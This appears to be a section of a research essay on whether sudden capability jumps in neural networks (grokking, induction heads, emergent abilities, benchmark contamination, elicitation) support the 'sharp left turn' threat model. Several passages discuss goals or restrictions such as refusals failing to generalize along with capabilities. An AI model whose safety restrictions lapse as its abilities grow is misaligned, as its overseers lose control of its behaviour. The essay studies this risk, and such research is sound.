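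Weight decay mattered just as much. On plain addition modulo 10, the network grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, in 27 per cent with weight decay of 0.01, in 90 per cent at 0.1, and in no runs at 1.0.

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. Ootani varied that order by training on one processor thread and then on four, with everything else identical. This changed whether training succeeded for 49 of 300 seeds. One seed went from 25 per cent accuracy to 100, and another from 80 to 0. But the number of successful runs barely changed, from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number of successful runs went from 86 to 85.

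This is a serious practical problem for analogue experiments. If a set-up groks in 27 per cent of runs, two runs that differ only in their seeds will have different outcomes 39 per cent of the time. A researcher who had also made one other change between them would be tempted to attribute the difference to that change. Ootani nearly made this mistake. Graphics chips appeared to suppress grokking in his early single runs, but the effect vanished when he paired runs by seed.

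*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports grokking times from about 1,000 steps to more than 100,000 for the same training set-up, and one seed that never grokked. The new ability may also disappear with further training. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained models far beyond the usual stopping point on modular addition and on a set of handwritten digits, and in both cases test accuracy fell back to chance. Experimenters should therefore report how long after the jump they tested a model.

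A network can pass a test mostly by memorizing. Ootani split *ab* + *cd* into multiplication and addition, trained one copy of the network on each, and joined the two copies. With 160 training examples in total, the pair succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network trained on 160 examples of the full problem never did. But the pair had mostly memorized small multiplication and addition tables. In one run, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the two numbers to be added had appeared together in the adding network's training data, and 10 per cent when they hadn't.

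### What a grokked network can do elsewhere

Nanda and colleagues' network can do nothing outside its task. Its only inputs are the 113 numbers and an equals sign, so nobody can give it a subtraction problem, an addition problem modulo 114, or a document to read. Its test set consists of other cells of the table it trained on, which are much closer to its training data than a held-out domain would be.

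Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) have the same table with the entries renamed. Because the researchers represent numbers with arbitrary symbols, the two tasks are indistinguishable to the network and equally hard, which shows how little it learns about numbers. But a network that has mastered one task can't immediately do the other, because it would first have to learn which new symbol corresponds to which old one.

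Ootani's network accepts ordinary text, but before he trained it on arithmetic it scored at chance on every standard benchmark and wrote incoherent sentences, and nothing in the arithmetic would have changed that. Grokking is generalization within a task, so however steep the learning curve, it has no bearing on claim 1, that capabilities generalize far into new domains.

### Induction heads

Early in training, language models go through a jump in in-context learning that has much broader effects. In-context learning means using earlier parts of the input to do better on later parts, without any change to the model's weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and components called attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens.

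An induction head completes patterns by raising the probability that the current token will be followed by the same token as last time. If a story has mentioned "Dursley" and the current token is "Durs", the head makes "ley" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. One marks each position with the token that came before it, and the other finds a position marked with the current token. The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones.

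Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage was below 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.15 nats means that a model gives the right token about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, and 0.4 nats means about 1.5 times as much.

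Induction heads formed during the same period of training. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never made the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found, on a controlled task, that the heads form just as the model's error suddenly drops, with accuracy reaching 99.99 per cent.

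The evidence for large models is weaker, since Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on them and sometimes had only 15 snapshots of training. They also mention another explanation, that the models may have learned at this point to make their layers work together, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. The shared cause would then be a bottleneck skill, and induction heads would be only one of its results.

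This gain is broader than grokking, because repetition occurs in stories, computer code and legal documents. It still falls well short of claim 1, because all those kinds of text were in the training data, and a model can get better at predicting legal text from context without becoming competent at law. Some predictions also got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice, the models became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter".

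### Transitions of many sizes

Some researchers who study the insides of networks suspect that training is full of sudden transitions, from tiny ones to a few very large ones, and that the overall curve is smooth only because it averages them. For example, if a model learned 1,000 skills, each in a single step at a random time and each worth a thousandth of the total improvement, the overall curve would still look smooth.

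Learning may be sudden because many skills need several parts to work together. Neither half of an induction head's mechanism is much use alone, so at first training does little to strengthen either. As one half improves, the other becomes more useful, and learning speeds up. This explanation is speculative, but it would apply to any ability built from interacting parts.

On this view, the formation of induction heads is a large transition. Olsson and colleagues found that it coincides with the only visible bump in the training curve, and they note that any bump from the onset of arithmetic would be far too small to see.

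Learning grammar seems to fall between a narrow skill jump and a general capability gain. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Attention heads first began to link grammatically related words. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling correct sentences from faulty ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" from the same sentence with "himself". Both changes remained abrupt on continuous scores, so they weren't artefacts of scoring. Most of a set of wider language-understanding tasks also improved suddenly when the attention pattern appeared. Several test scores therefore rose together, though all of those tests depend on understanding English sentences.

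In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million weights on simple stories and tracked eight abilities that depend on the structure of a text. With all five random seeds, three of these abilities peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed. Most of the word associations they tracked were more stable.

If this view is right, testing enough skills at enough points in training will reveal jumps, so a single jump is weak evidence of a broad threshold. Looking for a bump in the average training curve is an easy first test for a broad transition, but the absence of a bump doesn't rule one out, because better long-range planning might change very few next-word predictions.

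### How many tasks it takes to stop recalling

The small-model experiments that come closest to a threshold of generality vary the number of tasks in training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers to predict the next output of a hidden rule from up to 16 worked examples. The rule multiplies eight input numbers by eight fixed coefficients and adds up the results, with some random noise. Each set of coefficients is one task.

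A model can handle this in two ways. It can recall, by checking which of its training rules fit the examples best and answering with a weighted average of them. Or it can solve, by estimating the coefficients from the examples. Suppose each rule has one coefficient, which was 1, 2 or 5 in training. If the new rule uses 3, a recalling model will settle on 2 no matter how many examples it gets, while a solving model will get to 3.

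Raventós and colleagues calculated the best possible predictions for each strategy and compared the models' predictions with both. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model recalled those tasks and did badly on new rules. With more tasks, it gradually shifted towards solving. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the model recall more below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and solve more above it. For a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

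The scores changed smoothly with the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues infer that the switch would become perfectly sharp only with unlimited training on each task. Claim 1b would require a single model to cross the threshold, but none did, because they compared separately trained models.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar threshold with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by mixing up the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A model trained on few tasks memorized them. With more tasks, it learned to identify which training task it was facing. A large enough model trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn new ones from labelled examples in its input.

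It could also learn from collections of pictures it had never seen. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of a network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Pictures | Transformer trained on MNIST tasks | Ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
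| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

Digits and clothing have little in common, so this result is the best evidence in the group for a general learning procedure. The scores on photographs are poor, but ordinary gradient descent did worse with so few examples. A fair test of breadth needs that comparison because a low score can result from a hard task rather than a lack of transfer.

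Later work has found the shift from recalling to solving in many settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for several kinds of task, including predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the threshold remains when the training tasks have more structure, and that it does not depend on the choice of test tasks.

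The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used rules with ten coefficients, which can be pictured as directions from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere. They trained each model only on rules within a certain angle of one chosen direction, and tested it on all the others. Models trained on angles up to about 120 degrees did well only inside their training region, while those trained on wider angles did about equally well everywhere. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees.

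Goddard and colleagues call this generalizing to the entire task space, but that overstates the result, because the models had seen examples from nearly all of that space. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a training region that extends 120 degrees from its centre contains about 94 per cent of all possible rules, and one that extends 135 degrees contains over 99 per cent. Solving the missing rules is still an achievement, since they are the ones least like the centre of the training region. The results for models trained within just 45 degrees, less than 1 per cent of the surface, are more encouraging. These models did better on distant rules than they could have by picking the nearest rule in their training region.

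They also trained 480 models to see how the number and variety of training tasks interact. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new rules even inside the training region. Those trained on many similar tasks succeeded inside that region but not outside it, and only models trained on many varied tasks succeeded everywhere.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tracked which method a model used at each point in its training. The sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A model can recall which training chain produced a sequence, or it can count how often each pair of symbols occurs in a row, which works for any chain. Early in training, the models predicted from how common each symbol was in the sequence, a cruder method that also works for any chain. With enough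 training chains, a model then switched abruptly to counting pairs by forming an induction head, without a recall stage in between. As long as there were enough chains, their number didn't affect when the switch happened.

With an intermediate number of chains, however, the model used this better general method at first but then switched to recall, which predicted the training sequences more accurately. It kept the general method permanently only above a second threshold. Gibson and colleagues link this to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

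### How close this comes to the predicted mechanism

The later review of Soares's post describes the sharp left turn as one coherent solution replacing a loose collection of heuristics. Grokking is a small version of this, in which a network replaces stored answers with a procedure that nobody programmed in and that works on cases outside the training data. The abrupt change in Gibson and colleagues' networks is a looser match, because those networks replaced a crude general method with a better one and did not store answers first.

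The cause is different, though. According to the review, gradient descent moves toward the coherent solution because it scores better. In the grokking network, memorization already fit the training data, and the general solution replaced it because it needed less total weight. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the model moved away from recall even though recall would have scored better on the training tasks. With an intermediate number of chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks moved from the general method to recall as training continued. So training doesn't consistently favor the general method in these experiments. Which method a network uses depends on how many tasks there are, how much the network can store and how quickly it learns each method. The training data of a large language model surely contains too many tasks to memorize, but as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it's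 unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text.

The results partly support Pope, who expects broader abilities to require broader training data. In all these experiments, the models became general after researchers gave them more tasks or more varied ones. But near a threshold, modestly extending the data can change a model's performance on tasks that weren't added. That is a little closer to what believers in a core of general intelligence expect.

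The greatest shortcoming is that the new tasks all belong to the family the model trained on. The "fundamentally new tasks" that Raventós and colleagues describe are all linear rules with the same number of inputs. Kirsch and colleagues went furthest from the training tasks, but their new tasks still all involved sorting pictures into ten classes.

Such families can be very narrow. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network on many tasks of sorting items that differed in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. In training, one feature always decided the category. The network could then learn a new rule of this kind from 32 examples. It struggled when the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so that both features counted, although the items and the two categories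 looked the same. A model that crossed a threshold of generality in Soares's sense would have to generalize across much larger differences.

None of these networks has anything like a goal apart from its training task, so they can't show goals getting lost in the transition, which is the part of the mechanism that makes it dangerous. An experimenter could add a crude substitute by training the addition network to output a special "refuse" symbol whenever the first number is one of ten forbidden ones. The training set would include 30 per cent of the forbidden cells in the addition table, the same share as for the ordinary sums. After grokking, the experimenter would use the remaining cells to test whether the network adds correctly and whether it still outputs the symbol for forbidden numbers. If the addition generalized in most seeds and the refusals didn't, that would be a small example,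 within a single table, of a restriction failing to generalize along with a capability.

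## What can cause a jump on a single benchmark

Nanda and colleagues could reverse-engineer their grokked network to see what it had learned. With a large model, an experimenter often has only a sudden rise in a benchmark score. The rise may come from the way the benchmark is scored, or from test questions that leaked into the training data. The model may have started to show an ability it already had, or its developers may have trained it for that benchmark. It may also have become more capable in general. Several checks that distinguish these causes require only the models' written answers, so experimenters should store every answer from before and after the jump.

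### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give a point only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same, independent probability of getting each token right. If that probability is 0.80, the model gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time (0.80<sup>10</sup>). If it rises to 0.95, the model gets the whole answer right about 60 per cent of the time.

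| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Each row improves on the one above by the same 1.5 tokens, but the first step adds about one percentage point to the score and the last adds 49. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely score zero, and an experimenter might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

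Researchers used to call an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it, with no sign of it at sizes in between. The best-known argument that such jumps come from the scoring is Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. When only exact answers counted as correct, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

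They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and the choice of the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that other researchers had claimed there. (This would be stronger evidence with a base rate. If most tasks use those two scores, most jumps will turn up under them anyway.)

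*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty in a short time. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, because one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can ruin the result. The post adds that nobody may know how to split a hard task into simpler parts before solving it, in which case there is no smooth measure of progress.

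This reply matters for claim 1b, that capabilities generalize abruptly. The danger in a sharp left turn comes from the tasks a system can complete, so smooth improvement on an underlying metric doesn't make the claim false. It only gives some hope of predicting the change.

Some jumps remain when a continuous score replaces accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. On both, the probability a model gives to the right option starts to rise at the same point as its accuracy.

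Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. They reset the last layers of a small language model to random values 80 times, then retrained each copy on news articles with 10 per cent MMLU questions mixed in. One group of copies scored close to zero, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The two groups remained distinct on a continuous score. In experiments on addition with hundreds of random seeds, the typical run's score jumped at a certain model size, while the average over all runs rose gradually because the share of successful runs was growing. Anyone who trained only one model of each size would see a jump and take that size for a threshold.

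The copies that scored near zero on MMLU had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. So this jump was real, but the successful copies had mostly learned to follow the answer format.

An experimenter can check for a scoring artefact by re-scoring the stored answers with partial credit and recording the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The test needs enough questions to distinguish 0.1 per cent accuracy from 1 per cent, and the experiment needs training runs with several random seeds.

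### Using smooth curves as a warning

A text's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the text. In the ten-token example, if the accuracies are also the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens, the log-likelihood of the right answer rises from −6.9 to −4.3 between the first two rows, while the exact-match score stays below 2 per cent.

On seven BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the right answers had already been rising smoothly. In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda suggested that researchers might foresee sharp left turns by tracking the log-likelihood of dangerous behaviour, such as power-seeking, in the same way. They later clarified that the trend might show whether a behaviour will appear, but not when.

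One critic objected that only the curves of tasks that jumped had been shown. Tasks on which models never jumped might have equally smooth curves, in which case nobody could use the curves to predict which tasks were about to jump. Another pointed out that the log-likelihood of a sinister text can rise because the model is getting better at writing coherent text of any kind, so an experimenter would have to compare it with similar but harmless text. A third, using Soares's own example, said that the log-likelihood of a chimpanzee inventing algebra would be close to minus infinity, even though humans are close relatives.

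A defender of the idea replied that smooth curves are still good evidence of gradual change inside the model, and proposed a test. Someone who hasn't seen the large models' scores would try to predict them from small models, using the length of the answers and the spread of the probabilities.

Later evidence on a related kind of forecast is discouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether a model's overall error at predicting text also predicts its score on a task. The error predicted the score smoothly for only 18 tasks (39 per cent). Not all of the other 28 showed jumps. On some, larger models did worse, and others showed only noise or no trend. The pattern for a single task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study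 but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices.

These forecasts started from the overall error rather than the log-likelihood of the right answer, so they don't test the proposal directly. But they mean that an experimenter has to show that scores on a task followed a trend before calling one score a jump above it.

The chimpanzee objection seems the most serious for a sharp left turn. Measuring log-likelihood requires an existing text, and nobody can write in advance a plan that only a much more capable system could think of. The method is better suited to predicting jumps on tasks whose answers are already known.

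### Test questions in the training data

A score can jump because of contamination, which is when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and the training data of a new model includes 200 of them with their answers. The model gets 95 per cent of those right from memory and 40 per cent of the rest by working them out, so it scores 62 per cent. If the previous version scored 40 per cent, the score rises 22 points with no gain in ability.

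Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorized benchmark questions by showing them only the beginning of each one. Given "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models completed the problem word for word with "it true that 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power?" and then solved it correctly.

MATH-500 is a popular set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly 54.6 per cent of the time. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so 3.8 per cent of the time. Both scored zero on LiveMathBench, a set of more recent problems. Qwen showed the same pattern on the AIME, a yearly American mathematics exam, where it could complete 20 per cent of the 2024 questions but none of the 2025 ones, which were written after its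 training data ended.

A model that fails this check may still have seen paraphrased questions, or answers without the questions, so new test items are safer. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, which can't have been in any training set. An experimenter can also compare scores on questions published before and after the training data was collected, if the two sets are equally hard.

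Contamination can also look like a general capability gain. Wu and colleagues point to public code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions. If a new training set includes several of these repositories, scores could jump in several unrelated subjects at once.

### The same answers in a new format

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The simplest case is changing how the model presents its answers, which can produce large gains.

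Many automatic scoring programs look for a model's final answer in a box, a piece of markup that is standard in mathematical datasets. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On a question about average speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its trained version put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that read only boxes gave the point only to the trained model.

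Lyu used two programs to score the same answers to 500 science questions. Training raised accuracy by 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but by 9.8 points when any clearly stated answer counted, boxed or not. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights each and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0 when unboxed answers also counted, so 82 per cent of it came from a change of format. The share was 77 per cent when other language models graded the answers instead of Lyu's program, and still 79 per cent when the prompt asked for a box. But format explained almost none of the gain for one larger pair trained with a different recipe.

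An experimenter looking for transfer would use exactly these scores. After the developers trained on mathematics, scores rose together on three benchmarks that cover other subjects, but most of this apparently broad gain came from a single habit. An experimenter can expose the habit just by running both models' stored answers through a second scoring program.

### Random rewards

Training can also make a model more often use a method it already knows. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, giving each answer a 50% chance of reward whether or not it was correct. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

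This model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and that habit explains part of the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. After training on random or wrong rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent of its answers or more. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90 per cent would have added only about 8 points, and a rise to 100 per cent between 11 and 12. Roughly half or more of the 21.4-point gain must therefore have come from something else.

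Researchers disagree about why random rewards do anything at all:

- Shao and colleagues point to the training algorithm, which caps how far one update can raise a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the current probability, so tokens that are already likely have more room to rise.
- Wu and colleagues blame contamination. When they trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards helped steadily and random ones did not.
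- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect of the cap is too small, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They think stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so a random reward does less damage.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds a result consistent with elicitation. On LiveMathBench, where memorization helps little, scores rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

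Whichever explanation is right, random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. This makes them a useful control. An experimenter who attributes a jump to training on correct answers can train a second copy of the model with random rewards and see how much of the jump remains. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, though it had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse, so the control should be run on more than one family of models.

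An easier control is to get the best performance possible from the base model without training it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when their input is laid out as a chat, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to this layout. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step. Experimenters can also let the base model attempt each problem many times to see whether it could already solve it sometimes.

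### Why an unlocked ability still matters

If the base model reaches the same score with a better prompt, the training elicited an ability the model already had, and the jump is not evidence of a new capability, however steep the curve. But the sharp left turn doesn't require abilities to be new when they appear. Such a jump could be a small case of the overhang that Krakovna and colleagues describe, in which a model can't use its existing abilities until it gets a missing skill or input.

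A change of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can cause a large jump in a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. It belongs to a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet and is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, the source of Lyu's science questions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives scores for the same model with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent with the standard harness and 98.4 per cent with the other.

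This 60-point gain came from a change in the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

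Retained reasoning therefore seems to be a bottleneck, at least on these games. An experimenter can test how many other domains depend on it by switching the same two settings on and off for a dozen kinds of long task and seeing which scores change.

Dormant ability also means that two models with equal scores may improve by very different amounts with the same further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two versions of the same model, saved at different points in its training. Both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After the same further training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent.

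Mao and colleagues propose to measure dormant ability by training models with random rewards, since any gain must come from something other than the rewards. In one test, they trained two model versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent in its best run, and the earlier one from 2.5 to 9.5 per cent. These best-run figures need caution because choosing the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, which reintroduces information about correctness. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one. A similar comparison using other answers also favoured the later version, by 13.7 points to 2.9.

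For an analogue experiment, this means measuring what a model can do under strong elicitation before and after the jump. If the two measurements agree, the model already had the ability. The experimenter can then study what unlocked it and whether the model's restrictions held afterward.

### Training for the benchmark

Developers who care about one benchmark can design a whole system around it. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version in Chollet's series, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry in that year's contest scored 91.25 per cent on the private test, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85 per cent, and all the winning systems can run offline.

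EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the score comes from hidden puzzles, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. The system could still be specialized, because a developer who knows what the puzzles look like can generate thousands of similar ones, train on those and add methods that suit coloured grids. The system may then be excellent at unseen puzzles of this type and no better at anything else.

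Suppose a small specialist network with ten million weights, which takes in coloured grids and puts out coloured grids, had gone from 24 to 91 per cent on the benchmark. Like the grokked addition network, it couldn't attempt a task from another domain. A language model with the same score could, but if its developers had trained it on the same generated puzzles, the jump alone would be no better as evidence of breadth.

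A team's success in two contests shows that the team's skills transfer, but it is little evidence of whether either system's skills do, because the team can enter a different system in each. This applies to Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, ahead of Chen in second place.

To detect this kind of training, an experimenter can test the same reasoning in another form. They could replace the grid puzzles with puzzles about ordering words or seating guests, with rules of similar difficulty. A large gain on the grids and almost none on the new versions suggests specialization. Asking the developers what they trained on also helps, though they may not want to answer.

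### A gain that survives the checks

The remaining possibility is that the model really has improved. In an invented example, a model's score on a chemistry benchmark with short written answers rises from 30 to 72 per cent after a new round of training. The experimenter applies the checks in turn, keeping each correction in place for the next check.

| Check | Before training | After training | Gain |
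|---|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 30% | 72% | 42 points |
| A second program finds the answers | 41% | 73% | 32 points |
| Leave out questions that either model can complete from the first half | 40% | 66% | 26 points |
| Use the best prompt found for each model | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| Use 500 newly written questions in a different style | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

Eight of the original 42 points remain. With 500 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about six points either way, so the real gain could be as small as two points. The order of the checks affects how much of the jump each cause seems to explain, but not the last row. Partial-credit scoring isn't in the table because it is used for a separate question, whether the gain was sudden, which requires scores from throughout the training.

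Even a solid gain of eight points would only be a gain in chemistry. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, separates a benchmark score from the capability it is supposed to measure, and argues that several benchmarks together can give a good estimate even when each has faults. This works only if the faults differ, because they then tend to cancel out. The three benchmarks in Lyu's experiment shared a fault. The change of format accounted for 81 to 84 per cent of the reported gain on each, so averaging them would have barely reduced the error. An experimenter who wants to show a general gain should therefore use benchmarks that differ in answer format, scoring program and publication date as well as in subject.

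## Choosing domains that count as new to the model

To find out whether a gain like the one in chemistry extends further, an experimenter has to test the model in other domains. Claim 1 requires that training did not optimize for these domains and that nobody tuned the model for them afterwards. The first condition is hard to meet because pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, covers a large share of everything people have written. Gradient descent has already adjusted the weights to predict contracts, chess commentary and travel guides.

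On the strictest reading, hardly any written domain is new to a language model, so nobody could use written domains to test claim 1. On the loosest, a domain is new if it was missing from the latest fine-tuning data, so a model fine-tuned on algebra could count as generalizing when it solves geometry problems. A useful definition has to specify which training it refers to. The experimenter then has to judge how far the new domain is from the old one.

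### What "held out" should mean

A domain is held out from a stage of training if it meets three conditions:

1. Neither the data nor the scoring rules of that stage include tasks from the domain, or imitations of them.
2. Nobody used scores in the domain to make choices about the training, such as which data to include or which saved version of the model to keep.
3. The model gets no examples, prompts or tools made for the domain before the test, unless the base model gets the same ones.

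Developers can easily break the second condition by accident. Suppose they save ten versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 50 per cent in contract law, and test each on 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 55 per cent on average. Keeping that version produces an apparent gain of about five points from luck alone.

The experimenter should also record what the earlier training stages probably contained. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) is a good example of how to word this. Its researchers trained an interpretability tool on English web text and tested it in 21 other domains, including eight programming languages. They explain that "held out" refers to the tool's own training data. The language model under examination had probably been trained on all the test sources, though its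 pretraining data is undisclosed. For code and mathematics, which also occur in web text, they write that "held out" means "a different source, not a verified absence".

Holding domains out of a single training stage takes little effort, but it does take some care. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one model with reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems each. One copy got mathematics, one got programming, and one got questions from other subjects that require both knowledge and reasoning. To keep the third set separate, they had another model remove questions related to mathematics or code. It also removed questions that only required recalling a fact. They also compared 18 published models with their base models, but could only use models whose developers had disclosed the training data.

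An experiment of this kind can show that training in one domain caused an improvement in another. If a model's contract law score rises from 40 to 55 per cent after training on mathematics, and a control rules out other causes, the mathematics training helped, even if the model's earlier training data included thousands of contracts. But the experiment can't show that the model could master a subject absent from its training data.

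### Stricter kinds of newness

The easiest way to be stricter is to use test items written after the model's training data ends. This prevents the model from recalling the answers to those items, but their subject may still be familiar. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 41 years of clues from the American quiz show Jeopardy!. The model got 67.0 per cent of about 530,000 clues right, and it did barely worse on clues written after it was trained. It had presumably read about most of the kings, rivers and films in those newer clues.

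*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) makes a similar point about models that forecast series of numbers. It links including Wikipedia traffic figures in a training corpus to better forecasts of later Wikipedia traffic, though the effect is small (0.13 on a scale that runs to 1) and may have another cause. The paper's advice on choosing domains seems more important. It cautions that the domains that are easiest to obtain tend to be well published, so pretraining has probably covered them already.

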